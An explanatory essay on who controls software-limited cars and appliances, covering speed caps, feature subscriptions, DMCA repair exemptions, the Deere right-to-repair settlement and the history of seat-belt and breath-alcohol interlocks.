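# Human Override and Ownership: Who Controls Cars and Appliances That Can Refuse Their Owners

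## What does it mean to own a device that can refuse its owner?

Human override is a person's power to make a device do something, or stop doing something, when its software would do otherwise. It has become a question about ownership because cars, thermostats, vehicle chargers, medical devices and household robots now run software that acts without waiting for instructions and sometimes blocks them. A device refuses a command when it is physically able to carry it out but a built-in rule prevents it. The word "refuse" does not imply that the device has a will, since the rule is chosen by others, often the manufacturer and sometimes a lender, an electricity company or a legislature.

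A speed cap is a simple case of a device refusing its owner. Since May 2020, every new Volvo has stopped accelerating at 180 km/h (112 mph), whatever the driver does with the pedal. No law required this. Volvo argued that above certain speeds, neither the car's safety technology nor good road design can prevent severe injuries in a crash, and it accepted that it might lose customers over the cap. A dealer's page, Volvo Cars Palo Alto's *Volvo EX60*, lists 275, 375 and 500 kilowatt versions of the electric model launched in January 2026, all with the same "governed" top speed of 112 mph. Paying for the most powerful version, which starts at €71,100 according to ArenaEV's *Volvo EX60 P12 2026*, does not raise the cap.

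One answer is that that buyer owns a car with a top speed of 180 km/h. A car with a small engine has a top speed too, and nobody thinks its buyer has lost a right. Most drivers will never notice the cap anyway. In 2020, a reader commenting under Car Throttle's *All New Volvo Models Now Have A 112mph Top Speed Limiter* wrote that legal limits in most countries are at least 30 mph lower, so no one could really complain as long as manufacturers did not interfere with acceleration.

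In 2025 Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, interfered with the acceleration of a car it had already sold. The SU7 Ultra came with 1,548 horsepower and sold for the equivalent of $73,000. Stumpf (2025) reported in *The Xiaomi SU7 Lost 600 HP In A Software Update* that the company then sent out an update limiting the car to 900 horsepower in normal driving. To regain full power, owners had to record a qualifying lap time at an approved racetrack. The update also added a 60-second wait before drivers could use launch control, which gives the fastest possible start. Xiaomi cited safety, and some owners reportedly agreed. Many more protested that they had paid for the power, and the company reversed the change.

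The two limits feel much alike to a driver, but Xiaomi's customers lost something they already had, while Volvo's could know the top speed before they paid.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separable rights, which makes it possible to identify the particular rights an owner has lost. The standard statement is A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) introduced Honoré to new readers among economists. Honoré listed eleven elements. An owner may possess the thing and keep others off it, use it, manage it (that is, decide who else may use it and how), take the income it earns, and sell, consume or destroy it. The owner has security against having it taken away, can pass it on, and holds it without a fixed end date. When someone else's lesser right in the thing, such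 as a lease, runs out, that right returns to the owner. The last two elements are burdens, since creditors can seize the thing for the owner's debts and the owner must not use it to harm others. The list has no separate heading for modification, which matters a great deal once a product contains software. Modification fits best beside the freedom to destroy, since a person who may scrap a car may presumably also alter it.

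Honoré did not think an owner needs every item on the list. A landlord, for example, still owns a house while a tenant lives in it. So the useful question about a device that refuses its owner is which right the refusal limits, and by how much.

Volvo's speed cap limits the right to use. The Care Key, introduced with the cap, preserves the right to manage by letting the owner set an even lower top speed before lending the car to an inexperienced driver. Tesla limited the right to income. In October 2016 it told buyers of its planned self-driving option, then priced at $3,000, that they could let the car drive friends and family but could earn money from rides only on Tesla's own network. A commentary from that month, *When your car owns you*, conceded that Tesla might have technical reasons to worry about other companies' networks, but objected to a manufacturer dictating the purposes for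 which people drive. It also described a limit on the right to sell, Ferrari's contractual right of first refusal over used cars.

Owners have a duty not to do harm, which complicates any complaint that a limit takes ownership away. Someone who drives at 180 km/h past a school commits an offence but still owns the car. Speed limits, emission rules and compulsory brakes all leave ownership intact, because ownership never included a freedom to endanger other people. A law requiring a limit inside the device does not by itself end ownership either.

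A built-in limit goes further than the old duty in one respect. Ordinary law leaves the decision with the driver and punishes afterwards, and a court can excuse a driver who was fleeing a fire. Software that enforces the rule in advance allows no such excuse unless an engineer has provided an override. Volvo's cap is also a company policy rather than a law. Volvo Cars acknowledged that observers had questioned a car maker's right to impose it, and replied that it felt obliged to lead the discussion about what manufacturers may and should do. Whether a company, a public authority or the owner should make the final decision is a separate question, and Honoré's duty does not settle it in the company's favour.

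A refusal can be unwelcome without being mistaken. On a German motorway without a speed limit, Volvo's speed cap blocks a lawful speed. This is still not a false refusal, which is one that the rule's own purpose gives no reason for. The cap is meant to prevent injuries, and a crash at 220 km/h injures people whether or not the speed was legal.

Some theorists reject the bundle altogether. J. E. Penner argued in *The "Bundle of Rights" Picture of Property* (1996) that property centres on one right, the right to exclude others so that the owner decides how to use what is owned. On the bundle view, Xiaomi's customers lost part of one right among many. Penner's view makes the loss look larger, because the company could still cut a car's power by two-fifths after selling it. This seems closer to what the owners were angry about. The bundle is still the better tool for sorting cases, because it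 separates a cap on speed from a ban on earning fares, and the two call for different remedies.

### Title to the car, licence to its driver

Under Volvo Cars' *General Terms & Conditions for Purchase of a Volvo Car*, the company's contract for British consumers, title to the car passes when Volvo has received the full price. If a finance company buys the car and supplies it to the driver on hire purchase, the finance company gets title. The driver making monthly payments does not yet own the car, so a limit set by the lender is legally a limit set by the owner.

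A Volvo buyer owns the car outright but has only temporary permission to use some of its functions. The digital services come with the car for an initial period, usually three to five years according to Volvo Cars' *Terms of Services* (2025). If nobody renews the subscription, Volvo turns them off, which may impair other applications in the car. Under the British contract, the radio, Bluetooth, smartphone link, software updates, connected safety features and emergency calls keep working. An owner who skips a required update loses any claim against Volvo for faults caused by skipping it.

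That permission is a licence, which lets someone use, under certain conditions, something that still belongs to someone else. By contrast, when a company sells a copy of a protected work or a patented machine, its intellectual-property rights over that copy or machine generally end, which is why the buyer of a book can resell it without asking the publisher. By licensing the code in a car, a manufacturer can keep its conditions in force after the car is sold. American courts have disagreed about how far to accept a company's claim that a transaction was only a licence.

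Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), shows why such wording matters. Under the subscription agreement, Tesla may suspend or cancel the service if a customer stops paying or uses it for "anything unauthorized or inappropriate". The driver remains responsible for safe operation and every traffic violation, and Tesla limits what it will reimburse in a dispute to one monthly payment. For years customers could also buy the software outright. Before sales were due to end on 14 February 2026, Tesla advertised a last chance to "Own It Outright" and promised that the software would stay with the car "as long as you own it". Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, noticed the last phrase because the software had until then normally passed to the next private buyer along with the car. For customers who moved their purchase to a new Tesla, the *Full Self-Driving Capability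 Transfer Agreement* lets the company remove the software from that car if it decides in good faith that they broke the terms. In 2026, according to Gizmodo, one owner alleged that Tesla had altered his 2019 purchase documents to include the word "supervised", which the company began to use for the product only in 2024. If the allegation is right, buyers cannot be sure of keeping a record of what their licence covered.

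All this matters more when software does the driving, as Edward Durney, the founder of an electric-car company, explained in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *What if your car says 'no'?* (2018). A human driver is separate from the car and can be replaced by another, so car and driver are, in Durney's engineering term, loosely coupled. A computer driver is part of the car, and the manufacturer owns it. A chauffeur who refuses an order still works for the car's owner, who can argue, hire someone else or take the wheel. With a licensed computer driver, the owner can do none of these things unless the manufacturer has allowed for it. The owner's dependence grows with the level of automation, which determines how much of the driving the system does.

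Durney's remedy was a standard connection that would let any computer driver operate any car, much as any North American tractor unit can pull any trailer. He suggested that federal regulators, an engineering society or a certification company could define it. This connection would be harder to standardize than a trailer's. A trailer needs a coupling, two brake hoses and an electrical cable, whereas a computer driver depends on the position and quality of particular cameras and on how a particular car brakes, and somebody would have to test each combination. Durney's account of the problem is more convincing than his remedy, because an owner who cannot replace the driver has only the overrides that the driver's supplier provides.

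### Who sets the limit, and what the user can do about it

Refusals differ in who sets the limit and in what the user can do about it. Users can override a soft limit but not a hard one. A metered override falls between the two because it is restricted in size, duration or number of uses. An off switch ends the automatic function altogether. The table pairs each kind of limit-setter with a different one of these possibilities. Its last row covers demand response, in which a utility or grid operator requests or commands a change in a household's electricity use.

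| Who sets the limit | Device and refusal | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A Volvo that will not exceed 180 km/h | Nothing: a hard limit |
| Legislature | Intelligent speed assistance, compulsory in new EU cars, in a version that holds the car back at the speed limit | Press harder on the accelerator, or switch the system off for the trip: a soft limit |
| Lender | A starter-interrupt device that keeps a financed car from starting after a missed payment | On some models, enter an emergency code that works for a limited time: a metered override |
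| Utility | A thermostat in a voluntary demand-response programme that holds back the air conditioning when power is short | Leave the programme, which ends the utility's control: an off switch |

These pairings are only examples, since a utility could impose a hard limit and a manufacturer could offer a soft one. Who set the limit still matters because it determines where an owner can take a complaint. Voters can replace a legislature, and a borrower can pay the arrears. A customer unhappy with a manufacturer can buy another brand next time, but that is little help with the car they already own. Xiaomi's retreat shows that public anger sometimes makes a manufacturer back down.

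Whether a limit is hard or soft also depends on the person. The Care Key lets a parent set and change a limit that a teenager borrowing the car must obey. Xiaomi's racetrack test was an interlock, a mechanism that withholds a function until someone meets a condition, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four possibilities. For an owner with no approved track within reach, it amounted to a hard limit.

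### What people expected of machines in their homes

Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, asked potential users how they would feel about living with autonomous systems. They held two workshops of about 75 minutes each, with 32 people in total. Twenty were staff at the researchers' own university who came for free pizza, and twelve were visitors to the 2016 Mozilla Festival who were interested in the topic. The researchers showed slides about Donald, the fictional resident of an automated house, first in a rosy version and then in a bleak one. In the bleak version, windows open for no apparent reason, the house spends Donald's money on food he does not want, and lights go out while he is using them. Finally, the system sends his old car for recycling and replaces it with an electric one. The method comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who disrupted everyday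 routines to reveal expectations that people hold but struggle to put into words.

At first the participants liked the idea and often dismissed Donald's troubles as faults that engineers would fix. They began to have doubts when they pictured their own homes. They cared more about whose interests a system served than about how it worked. One participant imagined a house ordering a spare part that wears out quickly because the deal suited the washing machine's manufacturer. Another said the scenarios were not far-fetched for people in social housing, since landlords already install solar panels without asking, and that people who own and fully control their homes have less to fear.

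The exchange on control began with a car that will not start if its driver has been drinking. Paul (the names are pseudonyms) said this might seem a good idea until somebody is bleeding to death and the only person who can drive has had a couple of beers. He concluded that a machine must have an off switch. John agreed in principle, but did not want it to work at 70 miles an hour on a highway. Claire pointed out that a single switch for all the car's smart features would let her drive drunk but also turn off the cruise control and the automatic gearbox. She wanted a "sliding scale". Nilsson and colleagues concluded that people expect to be able to adjust how much a system does by itself, and that switching it off completely may be necessary only in critical situations.

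This reasoning is good, and Claire's objection applies to any device that bundles a safety rule with a convenience, but the study is a weak measure of public opinion. The participants were volunteers, many of them designers, researchers or IT professionals, and they reacted to drawings designed to provoke. One complained that the researchers had painted "a really stupid autonomous system". The participants had no working device to override, so the workshops cannot show what people do with an override once they have one. The researchers answered the objection about numbers by arguing that the expectations they found are common knowledge to any competent adult. That may be true of the wish to be able to intervene. It is much less obviously true of the sliding scale, which rests mainly on one conversation among three people, and the researchers did not count how many of the other 29 participants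 would have sided with Claire.

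## How do manufacturers keep control after the sale?

Manufacturers keep control over products they have sold by locking the software and by using contracts and copyright law against people who break the locks. The technology behind the locks often had a public purpose at first. Car makers turned to electronic fuel injection in the 1960s to meet emissions standards, and General Motors (GM) launched the first connected car service, OnStar, in 1996 to summon emergency help. Shapiro and Forelle (2024) argue in *Driving into a Paywall* that car makers now use such systems to collect fees. Manufacturers therefore need to justify each particular limit, even if safety or clean air once justified putting a computer in the car.

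### How the locks work

Manufacturers' basic method of control is a signature check. Before releasing software, the manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature for it, a string of characters that nobody without the key can produce. The device stores a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. When the device starts, it checks the signature and will not run software that has changed since the manufacturer signed it. This helps stop hackers from taking over a car's brakes, but it also stops owners from running their own changes, even harmless ones, because the check only establishes who approved the software.

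Security is a good reason for having the check, but a weaker one for giving only the manufacturer a key. Many personal computers run the same kind of check at startup and let the owner add a key. A car maker could fairly answer that badly altered software is more dangerous in a car than on a laptop, because it could make the car hit someone.

Pairing applies a similar check to parts. Each electronic part has an identifying number, which someone with the right software must register before the part will work in the machine. A farmer can install a genuine new part on a tractor and still have to wait for a dealer to come and register it. Pairing can make stolen parts harder to sell, but that does not explain why only a dealer should be able to register a part the farmer has bought.

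Other locks are outside the device. A tethered device depends on its manufacturer's servers, updates or permission after sale. When its owner taps a button in a phone app, the request may go to a remote server, which checks the owner's account before sending a command to the device. The manufacturer can remove a function by changing the account alone. A lender can use a similar connection to disable a car after a missed payment.

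Over-the-air updates give manufacturers more control, because they let the manufacturer rewrite the device's software. Xiaomi cut the horsepower of its customers' cars this way. In 2023 a group of Tesla owners sued over a mandatory update that they alleged had reduced their cars' range by up to 20 percent. Some said they had to pay for new batteries, which can cost $15,000. According to Shapiro and Forelle, the owners relied on California's unfair-competition and computer-fraud laws and suggested that Tesla may have committed trespass under the laws of three other states. Trespass fits the complaint well, since the owners objected to Tesla interfering with their property without permission.

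Remote updates let a manufacturer repair a dangerous fault overnight in cars whose owners would never have taken them to a garage. An owner who could decline every update could keep driving a car with defective brakes, which is an argument for making safety fixes compulsory. That argument does not cover updates that reduce range or power for other reasons. If a manufacturer combines both kinds of change in one update, the owner cannot accept the safety fix without also accepting the reduction.

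### Paying for equipment already in the car

In July 2022 BMW began to sell heated seats by subscription in some countries. The cars already had the heating equipment, and BMW switched it on for drivers who paid. Drivers protested even in the United States, where BMW had not introduced the fee, and the company had to explain that existing cars would not lose any features. Other carmakers also charged for features. Mercedes-Benz offered to increase the torque and maximum output of its electric cars for $1,200 a year, Subaru charged for remote ignition, and Cadillac charged for hands-free driver assistance.

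Manufacturers put the same seats and motors in every car partly because they then have fewer versions to build and can leave the choice of features until later. Buyers might gain too, for example by paying for heated seats only in winter or adding a feature that did not exist when the car was new. But subscription payments never end, even after the owner has paid off the car loan, and they stay the same or rise while the motor and battery wear out. Shapiro and Forelle report that surveys repeatedly found car buyers would rather not pay for subscriptions.

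Car makers told investors openly that they wanted to keep earning money from cars after the sale. GM forecast an additional $20–25 billion a year from software fees by 2030, and some car makers hoped for more than $15,000 per vehicle. Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, called the goal "true, digital recurring revenue". Companies have an incentive to give shareholders optimistic forecasts, so these figures are better evidence of motive than of what drivers would pay.

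Safety cannot explain the BMW or Mercedes limits. A heated seat endangers nobody, and if the extra power were dangerous, a yearly payment would not make it safe. Driver assistance is a harder case. Shapiro and Forelle point out that car makers advertise automatic steering, adaptive cruise control and parking assistance as ways to prevent injuries, and then withhold them from drivers who don't pay. But car makers have always charged extra for some safety equipment, and a system that needs fresh maps and frequent testing has continuing costs. A continuing fee therefore makes some sense for driver assistance, but much less for a seat heater, which costs the manufacturer nothing after the car leaves the factory.

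Shapiro and Forelle are right that electric cars do not require paywalls. They do not show that buyers pay more overall than they would if the purchase price included every feature, and this would be hard to show without knowing how car makers would have priced the same cars without paywalls.

Account-based features also complicate resale. In the paper's hypothetical example, a borrower subscribes to extra horsepower and then defaults on the car loan. After the repossession, the manufacturer could reset the car to its lower power, so the borrower would get no credit for the upgrade and would owe more. Lenders typically recover only about 30 percent of a loan's value by repossessing the vehicle. A subscription with a few months left would add little to a car's price, but the loss could be much larger when the owner has paid thousands of dollars outright for a feature, as many did for Tesla's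 Full Self-Driving software. A used-car buyer can't tell from inspecting the car whether a software feature will still be there next month, because that depends on the manufacturer's records and current policy.

### Tesla's rule on ride-hailing

Tesla's 2016 rule allowed owners to earn fares with self-driving cars only on the company's own network. It restricted the purpose for which owners used their cars, whereas most built-in limits restrict what a machine does. Customers were paying for self-driving software that did not yet exist, with a restriction that Tesla had not fully explained. The company said details of the network would come the following year.

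Safety is a weak justification here too. The same car on the same road is no more dangerous because its passenger has paid. Liability is a better argument, since a car that carries strangers all day will be in more crashes than one that is usually parked, and injured passengers may sue the company whose software was driving. But that would justify a higher price or compulsory commercial insurance on any network, not a rule that allows Tesla's network and forbids Uber's.

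Connecting Tesla's software to another company's booking system may have been difficult, but published technical requirements could have solved that problem, at least for rivals willing to meet them. The commercial motive is clearer, as *When your car owns you* pointed out. Tesla would be in a much stronger position to dictate prices and terms if owners could not turn to Uber or Lyft, and it might also gain an advantage for its own fleet.

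A condition like this in a purchase contract binds the person who signed it, but usually not a later buyer. In a software licence, it can bind whoever uses the software. A manufacturer that controls the server may not need to go to court, because it can suspend the account and leave the owner to sue. Warranties also put milder pressure on owners. In the United States, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act generally bars a company from making a warranty conditional on the use of its own branded parts or paid repairs, but the company may still refuse to cover damage that an owner's alteration caused. Volvo's British contract has a similar exclusion for owners who skip required updates.

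### Copyright law and the owner's right to break a lock

An American who gets past a software lock on their own tractor may break federal law without copying anything. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the code that runs an engine is a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses for the next three years.

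In a 2015 dispute over vehicle software, the tractor manufacturer John Deere told the Copyright Office that altered software could malfunction in an agricultural vehicle weighing over 44,000 pounds, that owners might disable emissions controls, and that access to entertainment systems could encourage music and film piracy. IPWatchdog's *John Deere, GM push back against consumer modifications of vehicle software* (2015) also quotes John Deere's and GM's view that someone who buys a vehicle does not own its software. Supporters of an exemption described a California farmer who lost two days of work whenever a hydraulic sensor failed, because the software locks prevented the farmer from bypassing the sensor while waiting for a replacement.

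Deere's first two reasons are serious, because a runaway tractor can kill and diesel fumes harm people who never agreed to the modification. Piracy is hardly a reason to stop a farmer from repairing a hydraulic system. Copyright is poorly suited even to the serious concerns, since it forbids harmless and deadly software changes alike.

The Copyright Office granted an exemption for vehicles that year. In 2018 it removed a restriction, allowing owners to have others do the work, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Copyright Office to Exempt Repairers from Software Anti-Circumvention Prohibition* (2018). The current rules (Federal Register, 2024) allow people to bypass software locks on cars, boats and tractors for diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification". A new exemption also lets owners and lessees access the operating data their vehicles produce.

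The exemption for household devices is narrower. Owners may break a lock for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, and the rules define repair as returning the device to its original specifications or to changes authorized for it. An owner may therefore fix a washing machine, but this exemption doesn't cover making it run a cycle that its manufacturer left out. Separate exemptions let people install other lawful programs on phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. These exemptions come closer to giving owners real control, because different software can greatly change how a device such as a router behaves.

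Copyright law gives an owner more freedom to alter a two-tonne car than a thermostat because the Copyright Office decides on copyright grounds and the evidence petitioners bring, not on how dangerous a device is. The vehicle exemption doesn't protect owners from the rules of the Department of Transportation or the Environmental Protection Agency, so a driver who removes emissions controls can still face penalties. Manufacturers can reply that no agency can inspect every altered vehicle, whereas a lock works everywhere, which is a fair point about emissions.

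The exemptions have practical weaknesses. The vehicle rules leave out programs "accessed through a separate subscription service". It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a heated seat whose software is already in the car, and few owners would want to go to court to find out. Section 1201 also bans the supply of circumvention tools, and the exemptions, which are granted every three years, do not lift that ban, so an owner may be allowed to break a lock but have no lawful place to buy the tools to do it.

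The exemptions also expire. In 2024 disabled players lost one that had let them use alternative controllers with video games, because nobody had filed a petition to renew it. The Copyright Office thought the case for it was strong and had urged Congress to make it permanent.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) exemption for medical devices covers repair but not modification. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supported bypassing locks solely to get data for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, and not to change a device, according to Kerwin's *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption for repair* (2024). Trade groups for medical technology challenged the exemption and lost before a federal judge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025). In September, Mealey's reported in *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device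 Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026) that they had also lost on appeal.

The next month, the Copyright Office announced that it intended to renew every current exemption except this one, which had drawn objections it considered meaningful. Supporters must now make their case again with new evidence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on this and nine other groups of proposals. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

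### John Deere and the right to repair

Permission to break a software lock is little help to a farmer whose combine breaks down during harvest. Right-to-repair laws instead require manufacturers to supply the parts, manuals and software needed for repairs.

Deere, again the fullest example, makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and it used to supply that software only to authorized dealers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, and several states sued Deere, alleging that it had unlawfully monopolized repairs, causing delays and higher costs for farmers. Deere agreed to pay $99 million in a separate class action in April 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026), and settled with the government on 8 July.

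Under its settlement with the FTC, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the repair resources it gives its dealers, "on fair and reasonable terms", for ten years. They will be able to clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must share any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealers have it. A statement by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented when the agency first brought the suit, gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for supplying the resources (Ferguson, 2026). The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* (2026) noted that the order would take effect only with the court's final approval.

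Deere had signed voluntary agreements with farm groups before, but 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* described the earlier victories as often half measures. Under the new agreement, Deere must file compliance reports, and farmers keep the right to sue. Deere and farmers can still disagree about what price is "fair and reasonable", and a tool that costs too much for one farm will mostly help independent mechanics.

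The restart provision also weakens Deere's old argument from emissions. If a farmer can safely have the same restart tool as a dealer, clean-air rules did not require a dealer to do the restarting. The settlement gives farmers the same means as dealers to return the tractor to the behaviour that Deere designed, but it does not let them switch off the emissions system.

State right-to-repair laws have spread quickly, but it is too early to know whether they will change what manufacturers do. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) listed eight states that had passed such laws and cited a count of more than 50 new bills in 22 states that year. Karl Bode, who wrote the article, had not seen any state enforce one of the new laws, though some were four or five years old. Within a week, Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under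 ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported a first lawsuit under Colorado's law.

### What owners get back

The oldest limit on a manufacturer's power is exhaustion, the rule that selling an item ends the manufacturer's intellectual-property rights over it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount on condition that customers use them once and not resell them, and it had fitted a chip to prevent reuse. The court held that Lexmark could not enforce the condition through patent law after the sale, but it did not forbid the chip. Exhaustion can stop a manufacturer from suing a later owner for patent infringement, but it does not make the manufacturer remove a lock, and it may not apply to licensed software.

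The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and lets them have the manufacturer send it to another company, such as an independent garage. In the United States, the proposed REPAIR Act would prohibit vehicle manufacturers from using technological barriers that impair an owner's access to vehicle data. A mechanic, and perhaps a lawyer, could use data showing why a car limited its speed, but neither measure entitles the owner to change that limit.

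| Legal counterweight | What the owner gains | Does it restore control over behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion after sale | Protection from patent or copyright claims over that item | No, the lock can remain |
| Right-to-repair laws and the Deere settlement | Parts, manuals and repair software | Only the original behaviour |
| EU Data Act | Access to the device's data, and the right to share it | No |
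| Section 1201 exemption for vehicles | Permission to bypass locks for repair or lawful modification | Yes, if the owner can get past the lock |
| Section 1201 exemption for consumer devices | Permission to bypass locks for repair | Only the original behaviour |
| Section 1201 exemptions for phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers | Permission to install other programs | Partly |

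American car dealers lose commissions when customers buy upgrades from the manufacturer over the air, so they have backed state bills that would ban subscriptions or give dealers a share of the fees. A ban would help owners, but giving dealers a share would still leave owners paying the fees.

### When support ends

The manufacturer of a tethered device can also stop supporting it. In October 2025 Google ended support for the first two generations of its Nest Learning Thermostat, which dated from 2011 and 2012. Owners could still set the temperature with the dial on the wall, but they could no longer control the thermostat from a phone. A device with no controls of its own would have become useless. Google said such early hardware was difficult to update. That is a fair reason to stop adding features, but a less convincing one for preventing a phone in the same house from turning down the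 heating.

Security gives manufacturers a stronger argument for shutting off old connections. Consumer Reports (2025), the American consumer organization, calls connected products "zombies" if they stay online after their security updates have ended. Attackers have taken over such devices to get into home networks and to build botnets, large groups of hijacked machines they control together. The owner of an old router may never notice that it is being used to harm strangers.

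Sometimes a government interrupts software support. In late 2025 and early 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission added certain foreign-made drones and routers to a list of restricted equipment, which in effect stopped devices already in use from getting updates. The agency then issued temporary waivers and in May 2026 extended them to 2029 because blocking security patches could itself create a risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026).

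Consumer Reports supports a bill that would make companies disclose how long they will support a connected product. Buyers could then compare a thermostat with five years of support to one with ten, but disclosure would not help them once that support ended. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* describes a proposal by repair campaigner Louis Rossmann that goes further. It would require smart devices to offer a local connection, so owners could keep controlling them after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Of all these measures, it comes closest to requiring manufacturers to leave owners in control. It also answers much of the security objection, because a thermostat controlled only from inside the house does not need to stay on the internet.

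## Should a car be able to refuse to start?

Most limits that manufacturers set for commercial reasons still let the owner drive the car. Lawmakers have considered cars that will not start, a harsher limit with a better justification, because many people die when drivers are drunk or unbelted. In 1974, about a year after the first cars with seat-belt interlocks went on sale, the US Congress barred regulators from requiring them. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule requiring all new cars to stop or restrain impaired drivers, but regulators have still not written it.

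### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, preferred equipment that protects people without their help, especially air bags, but these were not ready. From January 1972 it let manufacturers fit a warning light and buzzer instead. Drivers soon found ways to silence the buzzer, so from 15 August 1973 NHTSA required an interlock in every new car without automatic protection. The agency saw the interlock as a stopgap.

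The starter motor would not turn until each person in the front had sat down and then pulled out or buckled the belt. The system required this order because drivers had already learned to get around the simpler one. Even a driver who only wanted to warm up the engine or move the car a few yards had to do this.

*Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review of belt technology that Congress had asked for, found only one earlier trial of the seat-belt interlock that NHTSA had funded, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips in cars with a buzzer, and 56 percent in cars with the interlock. The difference between buzzer and interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers with each system said they would disconnect it in their own car.

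At least at first, far more drivers wore belts in cars with the interlock than in cars with the buzzer. L. S. Robertson watched traffic at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas and found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models with the buzzer. A larger survey in 19 cities, reported in Westefeld and Phillips's *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976), found early belt use of about 67 percent, compared with 28 percent. The interlock may not explain the whole increase, because the 1974 cars also had a new belt with the shoulder strap permanently joined to the lap strap. Much of the gain Robertson saw was in shoulder belt use, which rose from 7 percent of drivers to 48 percent.

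The gain then shrank. In February 1974, 64 percent of people in the front of 1974 models wore both straps. By November the figure had fallen to 41 percent (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975, *Safety Belt Interlock System*), and by the following June it was 35 percent. In telephone interviews, 33 percent of drivers said someone had disabled the interlock on their car, and another 13 percent said they got round it at least some of the time. Even with so many interlocks disabled or bypassed, people in 1974 models were still more than ten times as likely to wear both straps as people in 1973 models, where the rate had stayed at about 3 percent.

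Many of the complaints were justified. About one driver in five reported a malfunction, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. This was a false refusal, since the rule's purpose had already been met. Half of the drivers who reported a malfunction still had it when they were interviewed. Only 31 percent of drivers found the shoulder strap comfortable.

59 percent of drivers had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36 percent a favourable one. People who usually wore neither strap disliked it overwhelmingly, but so did 41 percent of those who usually wore both. Because they already buckled up, they gained nothing from the interlock and still had to put up with its faults.

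### Congress bans the requirement

Owners wrote to their representatives, and in the summer of 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Members were impressed by the "volume and vehemence" of the mail, according to Time's *SAFETY*. President Gerald Ford signed the final act that October. He called the system's goal laudable and urged people to keep wearing belts, but described forcing them to buckle up as "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

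The act also changed who could disconnect an interlock. In a letter that February, NHTSA (1974) had said that a dealer could not disconnect one in connection with a sale. The agency supported a wider ban on disabling safety equipment that would apply to dealers and repair shops but not owners. Congress adopted such a ban in *Public Law 93-492* (1974) but exempted belt interlocks and long buzzers, so dealers and repair shops could disconnect them for owners. A dealer could disconnect an interlock even before delivery if the first purchaser asked.

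*Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), the White House file of advice to Ford, includes a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The board did not favour the section on belts and accepted the bill only because its other safety measures outweighed the loss. Westefeld and Phillips cited an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths of 1972. The light and buzzer that replaced the interlock ran for only four to eight seconds and had no measurable effect. In a later test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers with the short warning buckled up, against 12.8 percent of drivers with no warning.

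States later began to fine people for driving unbelted, and belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about 75 percent in the early 2000s. The National Academies attributed most of the rise to these laws and to well-publicized enforcement. Fining drivers afterwards therefore succeeded where preventing them from starting the car had provoked a revolt. But reaching that level took almost thirty years from the interlock's introduction, and many people died in the meantime who would have lived if belt use had stayed at its 1974 level.

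Federal regulators still cannot require a seat belt interlock. Since 2012, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* has allowed manufacturers to use one to meet a safety standard.

A better design might have survived. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, later tested an interlock that let the engine start but locked the gearshift until the driver buckled up. About 80 percent of participants found it acceptable, while only 32 percent favoured an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. But the device at first blocked all sixteen participants who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling.

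### Interlocks for drivers with a drink-driving conviction

The most established way to make a car refuse to start is a breath-testing device fitted after a driver is convicted of drunk driving. The driver blows into a handset, which estimates blood alcohol from the breath, and the engine will not start if the estimate is above a set level. The devices commonly require more breath samples during the trip, so that a sober friend cannot start the car for a driver who has been drinking, and they keep a log for the authorities.

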